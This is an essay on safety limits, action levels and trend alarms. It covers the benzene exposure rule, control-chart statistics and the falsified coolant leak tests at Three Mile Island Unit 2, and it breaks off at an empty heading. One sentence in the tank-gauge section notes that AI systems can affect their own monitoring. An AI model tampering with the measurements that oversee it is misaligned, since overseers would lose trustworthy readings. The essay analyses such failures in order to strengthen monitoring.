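# Acting on leading indicators before a safety limit is breached: evidence from hazardous industries and its use in AI development

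## Limits, action levels and leading indicators

Organisations that run hazardous processes set limits on measurements such as pressure, leak rate or concentration. Passing a limit has a required consequence, such as a shutdown or a report to a regulator. Many organisations also record readings below the limit, and some attach alarms and agreed responses to those readings so that people act before a breach. Safety specialists usually discuss this practice under the term "leading indicators". Reactors, mines, refineries, hospitals and airlines all have versions of it, and AI developers have begun to build their own, though it is less clear how often the practice prevents breaches or accidents.

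Workplace air is an easy place to see the parts. Benzene is an industrial solvent and a component of petrol, and long exposure to it can cause blood disorders ranging from anaemia to leukaemia. US employers must keep each worker's exposure at or below 1 part per million (ppm) of air, averaged over eight hours. The government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *§ 1910.1028 Benzene*, also defines an action level at half that concentration. The employer's main duties change at each value:

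| Eight-hour average | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 ppm | Nothing further; may stop measuring that worker's exposure until something in the process changes |
| 0.5 to 1 ppm | Measure again at least once a year; give yearly training; offer yearly medical checks to anyone at this level for 30 or more days a year |
| Above 1 ppm | Measure again at least every six months; write and carry out a scheduled plan to bring exposure down; provide respirators in the meantime; tell the worker in writing what the corrective action is |

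In the benzene rule, 1 ppm is a *limit* and 0.5 ppm is an *action level*, a value below the limit at which a stated response begins. Some limits also require the operator to notify a regulator or the public of any event or reading past them, which makes that event or reading a *reportable breach*. The benzene rule has no such requirement. An employer who finds 1.3 ppm must notify the affected workers within 15 working days and give the regulator the written plan if asked, but does not have to report the reading unprompted.

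A *near-limit reading* is inside the limit but closer to it than normal operation explains. A reading of 0.8 ppm qualifies in a workshop that usually measures 0.2 ppm, but not in one that has measured between 0.75 and 0.85 ppm for years, though there may be other reasons to worry about the second workshop. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm or a breach but did not, such as a ventilation failure on a Sunday when nobody is at work.

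A *trend alarm* is a rule that signals when a series of readings departs from its usual pattern, even if every reading is within the limit. The medical part of the benzene rule has one. If a worker's haemoglobin shows a persistent downward trend from its level before exposure, and no other medical reason explains it, the worker must have a second blood count within two weeks. If the abnormality persists, the physician normally refers the worker to a specialist, and the employer must then move the worker away from areas where exposure may exceed the action level, without cutting the worker's wages. This is close to a *pre-committed response*, which is an action fixed in advance to follow an alarm, with a named person responsible and a deadline. The rule has no comparable trend alarm for air measurements. Readings of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9 ppm in three successive years would each lead to the same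 yearly re-measurement, unless the rise made the employer suspect a change in the process, which triggers fresh monitoring.

A *lagging indicator* is a count of harms or breaches that have already happened. A *leading indicator* is a measurement that tends to change before the harm or breach in question. Whether a measurement leads or lags depends on the event it is compared with. Benzene in the air, for example, is a leading indicator of blood disease but a lagging indicator of a broken fan. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) examined two influential documents, the report of the Baker inquiry that followed the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and a guide from the British safety regulator, and found that neither used the terms consistently. The guide classified indicators in three different ways, and a safety alarm that failed during a routine test counted as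 a leading indicator under two of them and a lagging one under the third. Hopkins concluded that the label matters little as long as the measure shows how well the controls work. But an early alarm has to come before the harm or breach, so it helps to specify which event each indicator is supposed to lead.

### Why half the limit

Leidel, Busch and Crouse (1975), in *Exposure Measurement Action Level and Occupational Environmental Variability*, worked out what a measurement of a worker's exposure on one day implies about that worker's exposure on unmeasured days. They wrote for the US research institute for occupational safety, in support of proposed standards for about 400 substances, all with an action level at half the exposure limit.

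Their model treats a worker's daily exposures as lognormal, a skewed distribution in which most days are moderate and a few are very high. The geometric standard deviation (GSD) measures the spread. With a GSD of 1.5, roughly two days in three fall between the median divided by 1.5 and the median times 1.5. If the single measurement is exactly half the limit, the probability that at least 5% of the worker's other days exceed the limit is 17% for a GSD of 1.3, 47% for 1.5, 72% for 2.0 and 83% for 3.0. Nearly all of this risk comes from day-to-day variation in exposure, and errors in the measuring method contribute very little.

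Leidel and colleagues wanted that probability at 5% or less. An action level of half the limit achieves this only where the GSD is below about 1.22, and they thought exposures varied this little in very few workplaces. At a GSD of 2.0, the action level would have to drop to 0.115 of the limit. They considered setting a separate action level for each worker but rejected this because estimating each worker's variability would take too many samples. Half the limit is therefore a compromise between protection and sampling effort, and a reading that only just reaches it gives less assurance than it appears to.

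The calculation also assumes a stable process, with no trends or cycles. The 1975 report acknowledges this and lists ways exposure can creep up, as when people close doors and windows in the cold season, ventilation loses efficiency, or production changes. It compares this to factory quality control, where output varies at random, drifts as a tool wears, or jumps when something breaks. One reading and a fixed action level account only for the random variation. Detecting drift requires repeated measurements. The proposed standards would have required a new one every two months for anyone whose exposure was between the action level and the limit, while the benzene rule requires one a year.

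### What a year without a breach can show

An employer can judge a process by counting breaches alone if breaches are common, but this method fails when they are rare. A process that breaches its limit once in twenty years on average gets through about 95% of years without a breach. If it deteriorates until it breaches once in five years, it still gets through about 82% of years without one. A year without a breach is therefore only 1.16 times as probable under the good process as under the bad one, so it is hardly any evidence that the process has not deteriorated.

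Assurance grows only slowly as the record without a breach gets longer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a rule for complications they had never seen: after *n* cases without the event, with *n* above 30, the risk per case could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence. By this rule, sixty measured days with no benzene reading over the limit are still compatible with 5% of days being over it. The rule also holds only if the risk is constant throughout the series, which someone worried about deterioration cannot assume.

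A record with one or two events is not much better evidence of safety than a record with none. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined the standard US injury rate, which counts injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, or about a hundred full-time workers for a year. If the true rate is one injury per period, 37% of periods will have none, 37% will have one and the rest will have two or more, with no change in safety. A firm that goes from one injury to two doubles its rate, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the 95% intervals are wide, at 0.18 to 5.66 for the first figure and 0.55 to 7.29 for the second. In the records of ten construction companies, 96 to 98% of the variation in the rate was random. The rate had reasonable predictive power only with at least 100 months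 of data, and most companies change their methods substantially in that time. The count also leaves out near misses, including those that could have killed someone.

Hopkins sensibly argues that a count is useful only when there are enough events to calculate a rate, which depends on the scale at which they are counted. An industry can track its deaths, but a single site may go many years without one. The site should instead count precursors that happen more often, going no further back in the causal chain than it must to find enough events. Refineries have since built tiers of indicators on this idea.

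The further an indicator is from the harm it is meant to predict, the harder it is to check the link between them. *Utilizing construction safety leading and lagging indicators to measure project safety performance*, a 2019 case study, tested whether more site inspections and safety talks went with fewer injuries. They did, but the effects were very small and were significant only for first-aid injuries. The study concluded that most single employers have too few injuries for an adequate analysis. Leading indicators are attractive because injuries are rare, but that rarity also makes it hard to test whether the indicators predict injuries. This is less of a problem for a direct reading of the quantity under the limit, such as ppm in the air, because its connection with a breach is clear.

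### Four conditions

An early alarm prevents a breach only if all of the following hold:

1. The indicator moves before the breach does.
2. The people who take the reading record it truthfully.
3. The alarm leaves enough *lead time*, meaning the time between the alarm and the moment the process would pass the limit if nobody did anything.
4. Somebody carries out the response, and the response works.

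Each of the cases that follow, from reactors to AI laboratories, depends on all four of these conditions. A programme can meet three of them and still achieve nothing. If each held four times in five, independently of the others, the alarm would prevent about 41% of breaches (0.8 to the fourth power).

Safety records can become misleading without anyone lying. Oswald, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found in *The use and abuse of safety indicators* that the measures commonly used in construction are open to both manipulation and misinterpretation. Hopkins describes how this happens once pay or reputation depends on a number. A manager with a target for the number of people trained can shorten the course, and one with a target for the number of audit findings closed can close them less thoroughly, both in good conscience. Counts of equipment failures are harder to improve this way because understating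 them takes some dishonesty. Readings near a limit probably fall between these two kinds of measure. Under the benzene rule, an employer can stop periodic measurements after two consecutive results below 0.5 ppm, taken at least a week apart. Someone still chooses the sampling days, although the samples must represent the worker's average exposure.

Lead time depends as much on how often people measure exposure as on where the action level is set. Suppose a worker's exposure is 0.5 ppm in January and rises by 0.1 ppm a month as a ventilation filter clogs. It reaches the 1 ppm limit in June. On a yearly schedule, the next measurement comes the following January, seven months after exposure reaches the limit, unless someone notices the filter sooner. On the two-monthly schedule of 1975, people would have measured 0.7 ppm in March and 0.9 ppm in May, before exposure reached the limit. A lower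 action level would also give earlier warning, but it would cause more *false alarms*, which are readings above the action level when the process has not changed.

### Predicting a breach and preventing one

OSHA's *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, defines leading indicators as "proactive, preventive, and predictive measures". These properties don't always occur together. An indicator can predict breaches, in that they tend to follow certain readings, even if what people do in response doesn't prevent them.

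The guide gives the example of a car plant that has too many trips and falls and adopts daily floor cleaning as its leading indicator. In one scenario, the workers meet the goal of cleaning every day, but people keep falling because the cleaning happens in the afternoon and the floor is cluttered again by morning. At the Texas City refinery, the company was measuring leaks, but the number did not matter to the people who could have acted on it. Hopkins reports that the refinery's yearly count of spills and other losses of containment rose from 399 to 607 between 2002 and 2004. The explosion came in March 2005. One refinery cannot show how well such a count predicts explosions, but prevention was hardly tried there.

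Medicine has the clearest theory of the difference between predicting outcomes accurately and improving them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who would have benefited go untreated and die sooner. Because the model predicted their early deaths, it separates long from short survivors at least as well as before, even though its use has harmed patients.

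A model can also become less accurate because people act on it successfully, and this case matters more for alarms. If doctors who previously treated nobody start treating the patients at high risk, and the treatment works, those patients do better than the model predicted and its measured accuracy falls. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after people start using it, using it has changed nothing, so it is useless for decisions. The proofs cover a simplified case, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, but the reasoning carries over easily to alarms. If an employer repairs the ventilation well whenever a reading reaches 0.5 ppm, no breach ever follows an alarm. Anyone who scored the alarm by the breaches that followed would count every alarm as false and might switch it off.

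When no breach follows an alarm, the alarm may have been needless or the response may have prevented the breach. This is why a false alarm is defined by the state of the process, not by whether a breach followed. An organisation's log of alarms and breaches does not distinguish these cases, so it cannot settle whether the alarms work. Somebody has to check what had changed in the process when the alarm sounded, or compare outcomes with those of similar sites that had no alarm, as hospitals have done in controlled trials.

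## How a trend alarm is set

Before it switches an alarm on, an organisation can estimate how many false alarms to expect. The usual tool is the control chart, which plots readings in time order, with lines marking how far they normally vary. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched one in a memorandum of 16 May 1924, according to NIST, the US standards institute.

In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) called a process controlled when past experience lets people predict, within limits, how it will vary. His opening example was handwriting. Someone who writes the letter *a* repeatedly cannot make every copy alike, but the copies vary within a range that differs from another writer's. Because even a controlled process varies, a control chart has to separate ordinary variation from variation with a cause worth looking for.

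Setting up a chart takes five steps:

1. Collect baseline readings, in time order, from a period when the process was working normally.
2. Investigate the odd ones, and remove those with a cause that someone has found and fixed.
3. Calculate the mean and the standard deviation of the rest.
4. Choose a rule for what counts as a departure, and write down what people will do when it signals.
5. Plot each new reading against the lines from step 3, without moving them.

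Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, call the written response to an alarm an out-of-control action plan. The response may be to stop the process or only to watch it more closely. Adding a named person and a deadline makes the plan a pre-committed response.

Shewhart put the lines three standard deviations either side of the mean. Engineers call them control limits, but "alarm line" is less confusing because crossing one has no required consequence, unlike exceeding 1 ppm under the benzene rule. The choice of three is a convention with some mathematical support. Zwetsloot and colleagues explain that no more than about 11% of readings from a stable process can fall outside such lines, whatever the distribution. If the readings are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped), only about 0.3% do.

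### Three rules and their false alarms

For most safety metrics only a rise matters, so an organisation can watch for high readings alone. The US nuclear regulator's guidance on reactor coolant leaks also includes rules of the following form. The chances are all calculated for independent, normally distributed readings from a process that has not changed.

A trend alarm can be set to go off when a single reading is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the readings are normally distributed, the probability of a false alarm on any one reading is 0.00135, or about one in 741.

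One rule triggers the alarm when at least two of three successive readings are above the mean plus two standard deviations. A single reading has a chance *p* = 0.02275 of being that high. The chance of at least two in three is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 0.0015.

A trend alarm can be set to go off after nine readings in a row above the mean. Each reading has a one-half chance of being above the mean, so the chance of nine in a row is (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512.

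The last two figures are the chance that the most recent three or nine readings satisfy the rule. They overstate how often a new alarm starts because the groups of readings overlap. For example, ten readings in a row above the mean satisfy the nine-in-a-row rule twice. On a new chart, the first false alarm comes after about 1,020 readings on average under either rule.

A team that uses all three rules gets false alarms from each of them. *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (Champ and Woodall, 1987) shows how to calculate the combined rate with a Markov chain, a model that tracks only the features of recent readings that matter to the rules, such as how many in a row have been above the mean. With these three rules, a false alarm comes after about 317 readings on average, compared with 741 for the three-sigma rule alone. At one reading a day, a team using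 all three rules would get a false alarm about every ten months if it watched one metric, and about every 16 days if it watched twenty unrelated ones.

The best-known set of combined rules comes from Western Electric, the Bell System's manufacturing arm, whose 1956 handbook taught four tests to shop-floor staff. A chart signals a problem when one point falls more than three standard deviations from the mean, when two of three consecutive points fall beyond two, when four of five fall beyond one, or when eight in a row fall on the same side of the mean. According to the handbook, using multiple tests detects real causes sooner but also marks more points when there is no real cause. In *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications*, Antzoulakos and Rakitzis (2010) report that, with the tests applied on both sides of the mean, the first test alone averages 370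 readings between false alarms and all four together average about 95.

Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen (2018), in *Sense and sensibility*, advise choosing the rules deliberately, preferably before data collection begins. If people keep adding rules after seeing the data, some rule will always fit the pattern that worries them. The intuitive rule of signalling after several consecutive increases is best left out. *Run Charts Revisited*, a simulation study of charts for health care, found that this rule performed so poorly that its use is questionable. The likely reason is daily noise. Even if a process rises by half a standard deviation a day, which is fast, each reading has only a 64% chance of being higher than the one before.

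### Adding up small departures

The three-sigma rule uses only the latest reading, so it is slow to respond to a small, lasting change. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up departures instead. Each reading *x* is first converted into standard deviations from the baseline mean, *z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation. The running sum is then

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *z*ᵢ − *k*)

and the alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is subtracted every time, so ordinary readings pull the sum back towards zero, and the sum never goes below zero, so a long good spell does not build up credit against a later rise. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, gives the optimal *k* as half the shift one wants to detect. For a given false-alarm rate, no other chart then detects a shift of that size faster on average. Common choices are *k* =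 0.5 and *h* = 5.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through an example with a baseline mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh reading, the true mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. None of the next eight readings crosses the three-sigma line at 65. The cumulative sum rises from 0.14 to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and then 5.91, which triggers the alarm on the fifth reading after the change.

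The figures below are average numbers of readings until an alarm, taken from that chapter and from Antzoulakos and Rakitzis. All three methods detect both increases and decreases.

| Lasting shift in the mean | Three-sigma rule | Four Western Electric tests | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 95 | 465 |
| 1 standard deviation | 43.9 | 9.2 | 10.4 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
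| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the three-sigma rule, and with fewer false alarms. The Western Electric tests are slightly faster than the CUSUM but give nearly five times as many false alarms. The three-sigma rule is better at detecting a sudden large jump or a single extreme reading. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore support running the CUSUM and the three-sigma rule together, and that seems right for a safety metric, which can change suddenly or gradually.

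### From the alarm to the limit

Suppose a metric has a baseline mean of 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.02 and a limit of 1.0, and people read it once a day. A fault then starts raising the mean by 0.01 a day. The mean reaches the limit on day 90.

The mean reaches the three-sigma line, 0.16, on day 6, but noise can push a reading over it sooner. The chance of a reading above the line is 7% on day 3, 16% on day 4, 31% on day 5 and 50% on day 6. On average, the first alarm comes at day 5.5, which leaves about 84 days of lead time, and there is a 99% chance of an alarm by day 8. The CUSUM has no real advantage here because the drift is so fast. Without noise, its sum would reach 5 on day 5 and pass it on day 6.

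The drift could also accelerate, with the mean rising by 0.01 on the first day, 0.02 on the second, 0.03 on the third and so on.

| | Steady drift | Accelerating drift |
|---|---|---|
| First three-sigma alarm, on average | Day 5.5 | Day 3.4 |
| Mean passes an action level of 0.5 | Day 40 | Day 9 |
| Mean passes the limit of 1.0 | Day 90 | Day 13 |
| Lead time from the trend alarm | About 84 days | Just under 10 days |
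| Lead time from the action level | 50 days | 4 days |

The alarm comes two days sooner under the accelerating drift, but the lead time is almost nine tenths shorter. Extrapolating from the early readings would overstate the time left. On day 4 the mean is 0.20 and has just risen by 0.04. At that rate it would reach the limit in 20 more days, but it does so in nine. A response that takes two weeks would therefore be too late, although it would leave ample time under the slower drift. Because the first few days of readings do not reliably show which drift is under way, it is safer to plan the response for the fastest plausible drift than for the one the chart seems to show.

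These lead times are also long because the limit is 45 standard deviations above the baseline. If the limit were 0.20, the steady drift would reach it on day 10, leaving about four and a half days of warning, and the accelerating drift would reach it on day 4, leaving less than one. No rule can give much warning when a process normally runs close to its limit.

When the limit is distant, many alarms will concern changes too small to matter. A lasting rise from 0.10 to 0.12 is a full standard deviation, and the CUSUM would signal it in about ten days, but it brings the process hardly any closer to the limit of 1.0. Zwetsloot and colleagues object to the assumption in most research that every change needs detecting as fast as possible, and they recommend wider lines where a process is far from its limit. The argument for narrow lines is that a small rise may be the start of a large one. They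 seem worth having if the first response is simple, such as taking a second reading and checking the equipment, but probably not if it is a shutdown.

### Correlated readings

All the false-alarm rates above assume that each reading is independent of the last. Readings taken close together usually aren't. For example, a furnace that is hot at noon is still hot a minute later. Successive measurements of one AI model during training probably aren't independent either, since each version of the model starts from the one before.

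Suppose each reading has a two-in-three chance of falling on the same side of the mean as the previous one, instead of one in two. The chance of nine in a row above the mean is then 1/2 × (2/3)⁸, or about 1 in 51. That is ten times the nominal rate, even though the process has not changed.

Measuring more often causes more false alarms, even when the measurements are uncorrelated. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory that forms 30 groups of temperature readings an hour. If the groups were independent, the three-sigma rule would give a false alarm about every 12 hours of production. On the real data, classical charts would have stopped production far more often than the factory's existing rules did.

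The standard remedy for correlated readings is to predict each one from those before it and chart the prediction errors. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise fitting the prediction model on the first part of the baseline and setting the alarm lines from its errors on the second part. The method loses some sensitivity because the predictions adjust to part of any real change. In the simplest such model, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings, a lasting rise of one standard deviation in the readings raises the errors by only 0.58 of their standard deviation.

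### A baseline that already contains the fault

If the fault is present while people collect the baseline, the chart's limits are calculated as if the fault were normal. If the same metric had already moved to 0.20 for the last ten of thirty baseline readings, the mean would be 0.133 and the standard deviation 0.051. That would put the three-sigma line at about 0.29 instead of 0.16, so a process running at double its normal level would be well inside the lines. Most of the increase in the three-sigma line comes from the standard deviation, which now includes the jump.

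Shewhart calculated the standard deviation of 204 measurements of electrical insulation resistance in two ways. Across the whole record it was 465, but estimated from the spread within consecutive groups of four it was 328. The difference came from shifts in the process between groups, and alarm lines based on the larger figure would have been less likely to reveal them. He therefore recommended small groups in time order, and stressed that the method is meaningless if nobody has recorded the order.

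This remedy works badly with correlated readings. The Western Electric handbook uses an extreme form of it, setting the lines for single readings from the average difference between neighbours. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, their differences are smaller than they would be if the readings were independent, and the method underestimates the standard deviation by 29%. The nominal three-sigma line then lies only 2.1 true standard deviations above the mean, and one reading in 59 crosses it by chance. Whoever sets the line needs knowledge of the process as well as statistics to tell whether neighbouring readings are similar because of ordinary correlation or because the process has been shifting.

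Removing suspicious readings from the baseline only partly solves the problem. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that removing valid readings biases the estimates. Removing every high reading makes the alarm lines too tight and causes too many alarms.

Even a clean baseline gives only an estimate of the standard deviation. The textbook chapter simulated a commonly recommended baseline of 25 groups of four or five readings, and the estimate was more than 10% too low about one time in ten. An estimate 10% too low puts the three-sigma line at 2.7 true standard deviations and raises the false-alarm rate from one in 741 readings to one in 288. The chapter describes a way to widen the lines to allow for this, which in one example with a baseline of 100 readings raised the multiplier on the standard deviation from 2.9 to 3.4.

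### A baseline that moves with the process

Processes change for legitimate reasons, so a chart with an old baseline will eventually signal all the time. But updating the baseline by recalculating the mean and standard deviation every day from, say, the previous thirty readings can disable the alarm entirely.

Once the steady drift of 0.01 a day has gone on for more than thirty days, the mean of the previous thirty readings lags 15.5 days behind the process, so a typical new reading is 0.155 above it. But a month of drift also raises the standard deviation of those readings from 0.02 to about 0.089. The three-sigma line is therefore about 0.27 above the moving mean, and the readings stay far below it all the way to the safety limit. A faster drift does not help, because it widens the lines in the same proportion. On a perfectly straight trend, each new reading is always about 1.7 or 1.8 of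 the recalculated standard deviations above the recalculated mean. An alarm may well sound in the first two or three weeks, while most of the thirty readings predate the fault, but if nobody acts on it then, another is unlikely.

Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend reviewing the baseline regularly and updating it only if the process appears stable and the difference has practical importance. They suggest an increase in false alarms as one trigger for a review. This is reasonable in a factory but needs care in a safety setting, because an alarm with no identified cause may be false or may be the first sign of a fault that nobody understands yet. A second chart that keeps the original baseline is an easy safeguard, much like the pre-exposure blood count in the benzene rule.

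### Events too rare to chart

Some metrics count separate events, such as near misses. If several happen each month, a chart of monthly counts works, with alarm lines based on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events at a constant rate. If they happen only a few times a year, most monthly counts are zero and the chart is nearly useless.

The alternative is to chart the time between events, which gets shorter as a process worsens. The three-sigma rule doesn't work for these gaps because, at a constant event rate, they follow the exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The lower line would therefore sit at minus twice the mean, and a gap can't be negative. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn about a popular workaround, which is to transform the gaps mathematically so that they look roughly normal. One study found that this made decreases in the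 average gap exceptionally hard to detect, and those decreases are what a safety team is looking for.

A line taken directly from the exponential distribution avoids both problems, but a single gap carries little information. If events normally come 100 days apart, an alarm with a false-alarm chance of 0.00135 per gap would require two events within about three hours. Adding gaps together works better. The chance that three successive gaps total less than *t* days is

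1 − e^(−*x*) (1 + *x* + *x*²/2), where *x* = *t* / (average gap)

For an average gap of 100 days, this comes to 5% at *t* = 82. The alarm therefore sounds whenever an event is the fourth within 82 days. About one event in twenty would set it off by chance, giving a false alarm every five or six years, or somewhat less often because successive checks overlap. If the true rate triples, each event has about a 45% chance of setting off the alarm once all three gaps fall after the increase. But three such gaps take 100 days on average, so even a correct warning is slow.

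For the process in the previous section that breaches its limit once in twenty years, the same rule would raise an alarm only after four breaches in about sixteen years, which is far too late to be useful.

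## Three Mile Island leak tests: how near-limit readings were discarded

Every method in the previous section depends on every reading being plotted on the chart. At Three Mile Island Unit 2, a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, operators discarded the results of at least half their coolant leak tests before the accident of 28 March 1979, and falsified some of the others. Prosecutors did not allege that this contributed to the accident. The case is unusually well documented because regulators and prosecutors worked on it for much of the following decade.

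The coolant is purified water that carries heat away from the reactor, and a little of it always escapes through valves and seals. Unit 2's licence allowed 10 gallons a minute (gpm) of leakage in total, but only 1 gpm from sources that staff had not identified. *Three Mile Island Nuclear Generating Station Unit 2* (Hayes, 1984), an investigation report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reprints the prosecutors' explanation that an unidentified leak might come from a fault in the pipes or the reactor vessel, so staff needed to notice even a slight increase. The 1 gpm limit therefore also served as an early warning of a more serious failure. If leakage exceeded that limit, the operating company, Metropolitan Edison, had four hours to reduce it, six more to put the reactor on hot standby and another 30 to shut it down completely.

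### Why the results scattered

The licence required a leak test at least once every 72 hours of steady operation. The company ran one every eight-hour shift, and often more. Operators compared the water in the system at the start and end of a period, usually an hour, and treated any unexplained loss as leakage. The neighbouring reactor, Unit 1, used the same kind of test. An inspection report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1984) gives the steps there:

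1. Record the temperatures and water levels at the start and end of the test, including the level in the make-up tank, which replaces lost coolant.
2. Convert the levels into quantities of water, correct for thermal expansion, and take the difference.
3. Subtract the water that collected in a drain tank.
4. Subtract leaks that the operators had already identified and a fixed 0.51 gpm for evaporation.

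The remainder is small, so modest measurement errors can be larger than it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licence conditions for Unit 1 put each inch of water in the make-up tank at 31 gallons. A leak of 1 gpm would therefore lower the level by just under two inches in an hour, which was one graduation on the tank's chart recorder. Unit 1's procedure also left out some temperature corrections, ignored pressure changes and used wrong values to convert levels into volumes. Of 121 Unit 1 tests from May and June 1978, 48 gave a negative unidentified leak rate, as if water were leaking into the reactor.

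Unit 2's test also had calculation errors, and its results varied widely and did not match the state of the plant. Unit 2's Supervisor of Operations told investigators that the results on file were as "worthless as the ones being thrown away". He relied on operators scanning the control room instruments, although he knew this did not satisfy the licence. Staff therefore had some reason to distrust a failed test. The company's procedures allowed them to disqualify such a test by filing a written exception, but they never filed one for the leak test.

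### Discarding results and adjusting the tank

In early 1978, one operator gave his foreman a test result above 1 gpm. Soon afterwards three supervisors approached the operator, and one swore and told him they did not want to see the result. Operators filed the passing results and discarded the rest. They and their supervisors took the 72-hour rule to mean that one pass every three days was enough, even if the tests in between had failed.

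On 18 October 1978 an NRC inspector found several failed tests on a desk in the control room and rejected this interpretation. The company promised to instruct its staff and sent the NRC a report stating that leakage had returned within the limit that morning. Hayes traced this claim to a test result of 1.2939 gpm, which someone had rounded down to 1 in a handwritten note. The inspector at first approved the rounding, but the approval was later reversed and the company stopped the practice. According to the prosecutors, the only instruction the operators remembered from the episode was to throw failed tests away and not leave them lying around.

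After a shutdown in January 1979, most operators found it extremely difficult to get a result within the limit, however often they ran the test. Some altered the test by adding water to the make-up tank. Adding water was legitimate if the operator entered the amount in the computer, because the program then corrected for it. If the operator did not enter it, adding 60 gallons during a one-hour test lowered the calculated leak rate by 1 gpm.

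Adding hydrogen to the make-up tank was a less obvious way to alter a test result. Staff routinely did this to prevent oxidation in the pipes, but at Unit 2 it also made the water level appear higher than it was. Inspectors found the likely mechanism at Unit 1, where the level gauge's pipework had a loop that could trap water. The gauge compares the pressure at the bottom of the tank with the pressure of the gas above the water. Trapped water keeps part of any rise in gas pressure from reaching one side of the gauge, so the gauge shows more water than the tank holds. Adding hydrogen had the greatest effect near the end of a test. The people running the test could therefore change the gauge's reading, and the same problem arises with AI systems that can affect their own monitoring.

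### What the investigations found

In May 1979, Harold Hartman, a former Unit 2 control room operator, told NRC staff about the falsification. The NRC did not investigate until March 1980, when he took his account to television. Three more operators then admitted adding hydrogen to change results. Others denied any manipulation, but all seven operators the NRC questioned in depth agreed that discarding failed tests was routine and that their immediate supervisors knew.

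The extent of the manipulation remained in dispute. The NRC's first review covered about 165 filed tests, none with a result above the limit. It found ten in which added water had brought the result within the limit and three affected by hydrogen. The prosecutors' experts later counted about 30 unreported water additions between the October inspection and the accident. The company's experts accepted only four, arguing that ordinary fluctuations in the plant could look like small additions. The two sides also disagreed about whether unidentified leakage had really exceeded 1 gpm in March 1979, which the discarded results might have helped to settle.

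A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hearing board took evidence for 33 days and reported in 1987. It found that operators had discarded at least half the tests, that many had manipulated or falsified results, and that almost nobody trusted the computer's figures, according to the NRC's summary in an order of April 1988. Operators felt a general pressure to keep the plant running but did not expect to be punished for a failed test. The board found the shift supervisors, the Supervisor of Operations and three other managers guilty of "culpable neglect", and held the Supervisor of Operations more responsible than any other individual. The NRC attributed the irregularities to management's failures in training and procedures. It lifted the employment restrictions it had placed on Unit 2's former staff, except those on the Supervisor of Operations.

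The criminal case had ended in February 1984 with a plea agreement. Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one count of using a test procedure that did not measure leakage accurately or meaningfully, and did not contest six other counts. It specifically did not admit that it had kept using the procedure to make leakage appear acceptable. Prosecutors dropped the remaining four counts, including one of concealing the test's inaccuracy from the NRC. The company paid the maximum fine of $45,000 and gave $1 million for emergency planning near the plant.

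The findings on Unit 1 were much milder. Inspectors compared 645 tests from the year to March 1979 with the plant's charts and logs. They found seven apparent additions of hydrogen, seven of water and eleven cases in which operators had drained and replaced coolant during a test. Operators had not properly included any of these in the calculation. Only 17 test records were missing. The inspectors saw signs of practices similar to those alleged at Unit 2, but staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later concluded that the evidence did not support a finding of intentional manipulation. The NRC proposed no civil penalty for Unit 1.

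### Repeating a test until it passes

Discarding failed tests can hide a leak even if nobody tampers with the tank. Suppose the test's error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 gpm, and is independent between tests. One test per shift gives nine attempts in 72 hours. The last column below shows the average of the passing results, which are the only ones on file.

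| True leak rate (gpm) | Chance that one test passes | Chance of at least one pass in nine | Average filed result (gpm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | Almost 100% | 0.36 |
| 1.3 | 27% | 94% | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 16% | 79% | 0.74 |
| 2.0 | 2% | 19% | 0.81 |

At a leak rate of 1.3 gpm, nearly three in four tests fail, yet the operators can almost always file a pass within three days. The filed results also hide most of any trend. When the true rate triples from 0.5 to 1.5 gpm, the average filed result rises by only 0.38 gpm and stays well under the limit. US reactors later adopted trend rules for coolant leaks, but such rules work poorly when people have discarded every high reading.

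The number of attempts would be a much better indicator, because in this example the share of tests that fail rises from 16% to 84% as the leak grows from 0.5 to 1.5 gpm. Unit 2's operators noticed something like this in early 1979, when passing results became hard to get, but they kept no chartable record of the failures. The real test may also have been biased. The company reported in October 1978 that errors in the procedure made leakage look greater than it was. If so, some of the failures were false alarms. That would have been a good reason to repair the test, and the failed results would have helped to find the error.

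### Looking for a gap at the threshold

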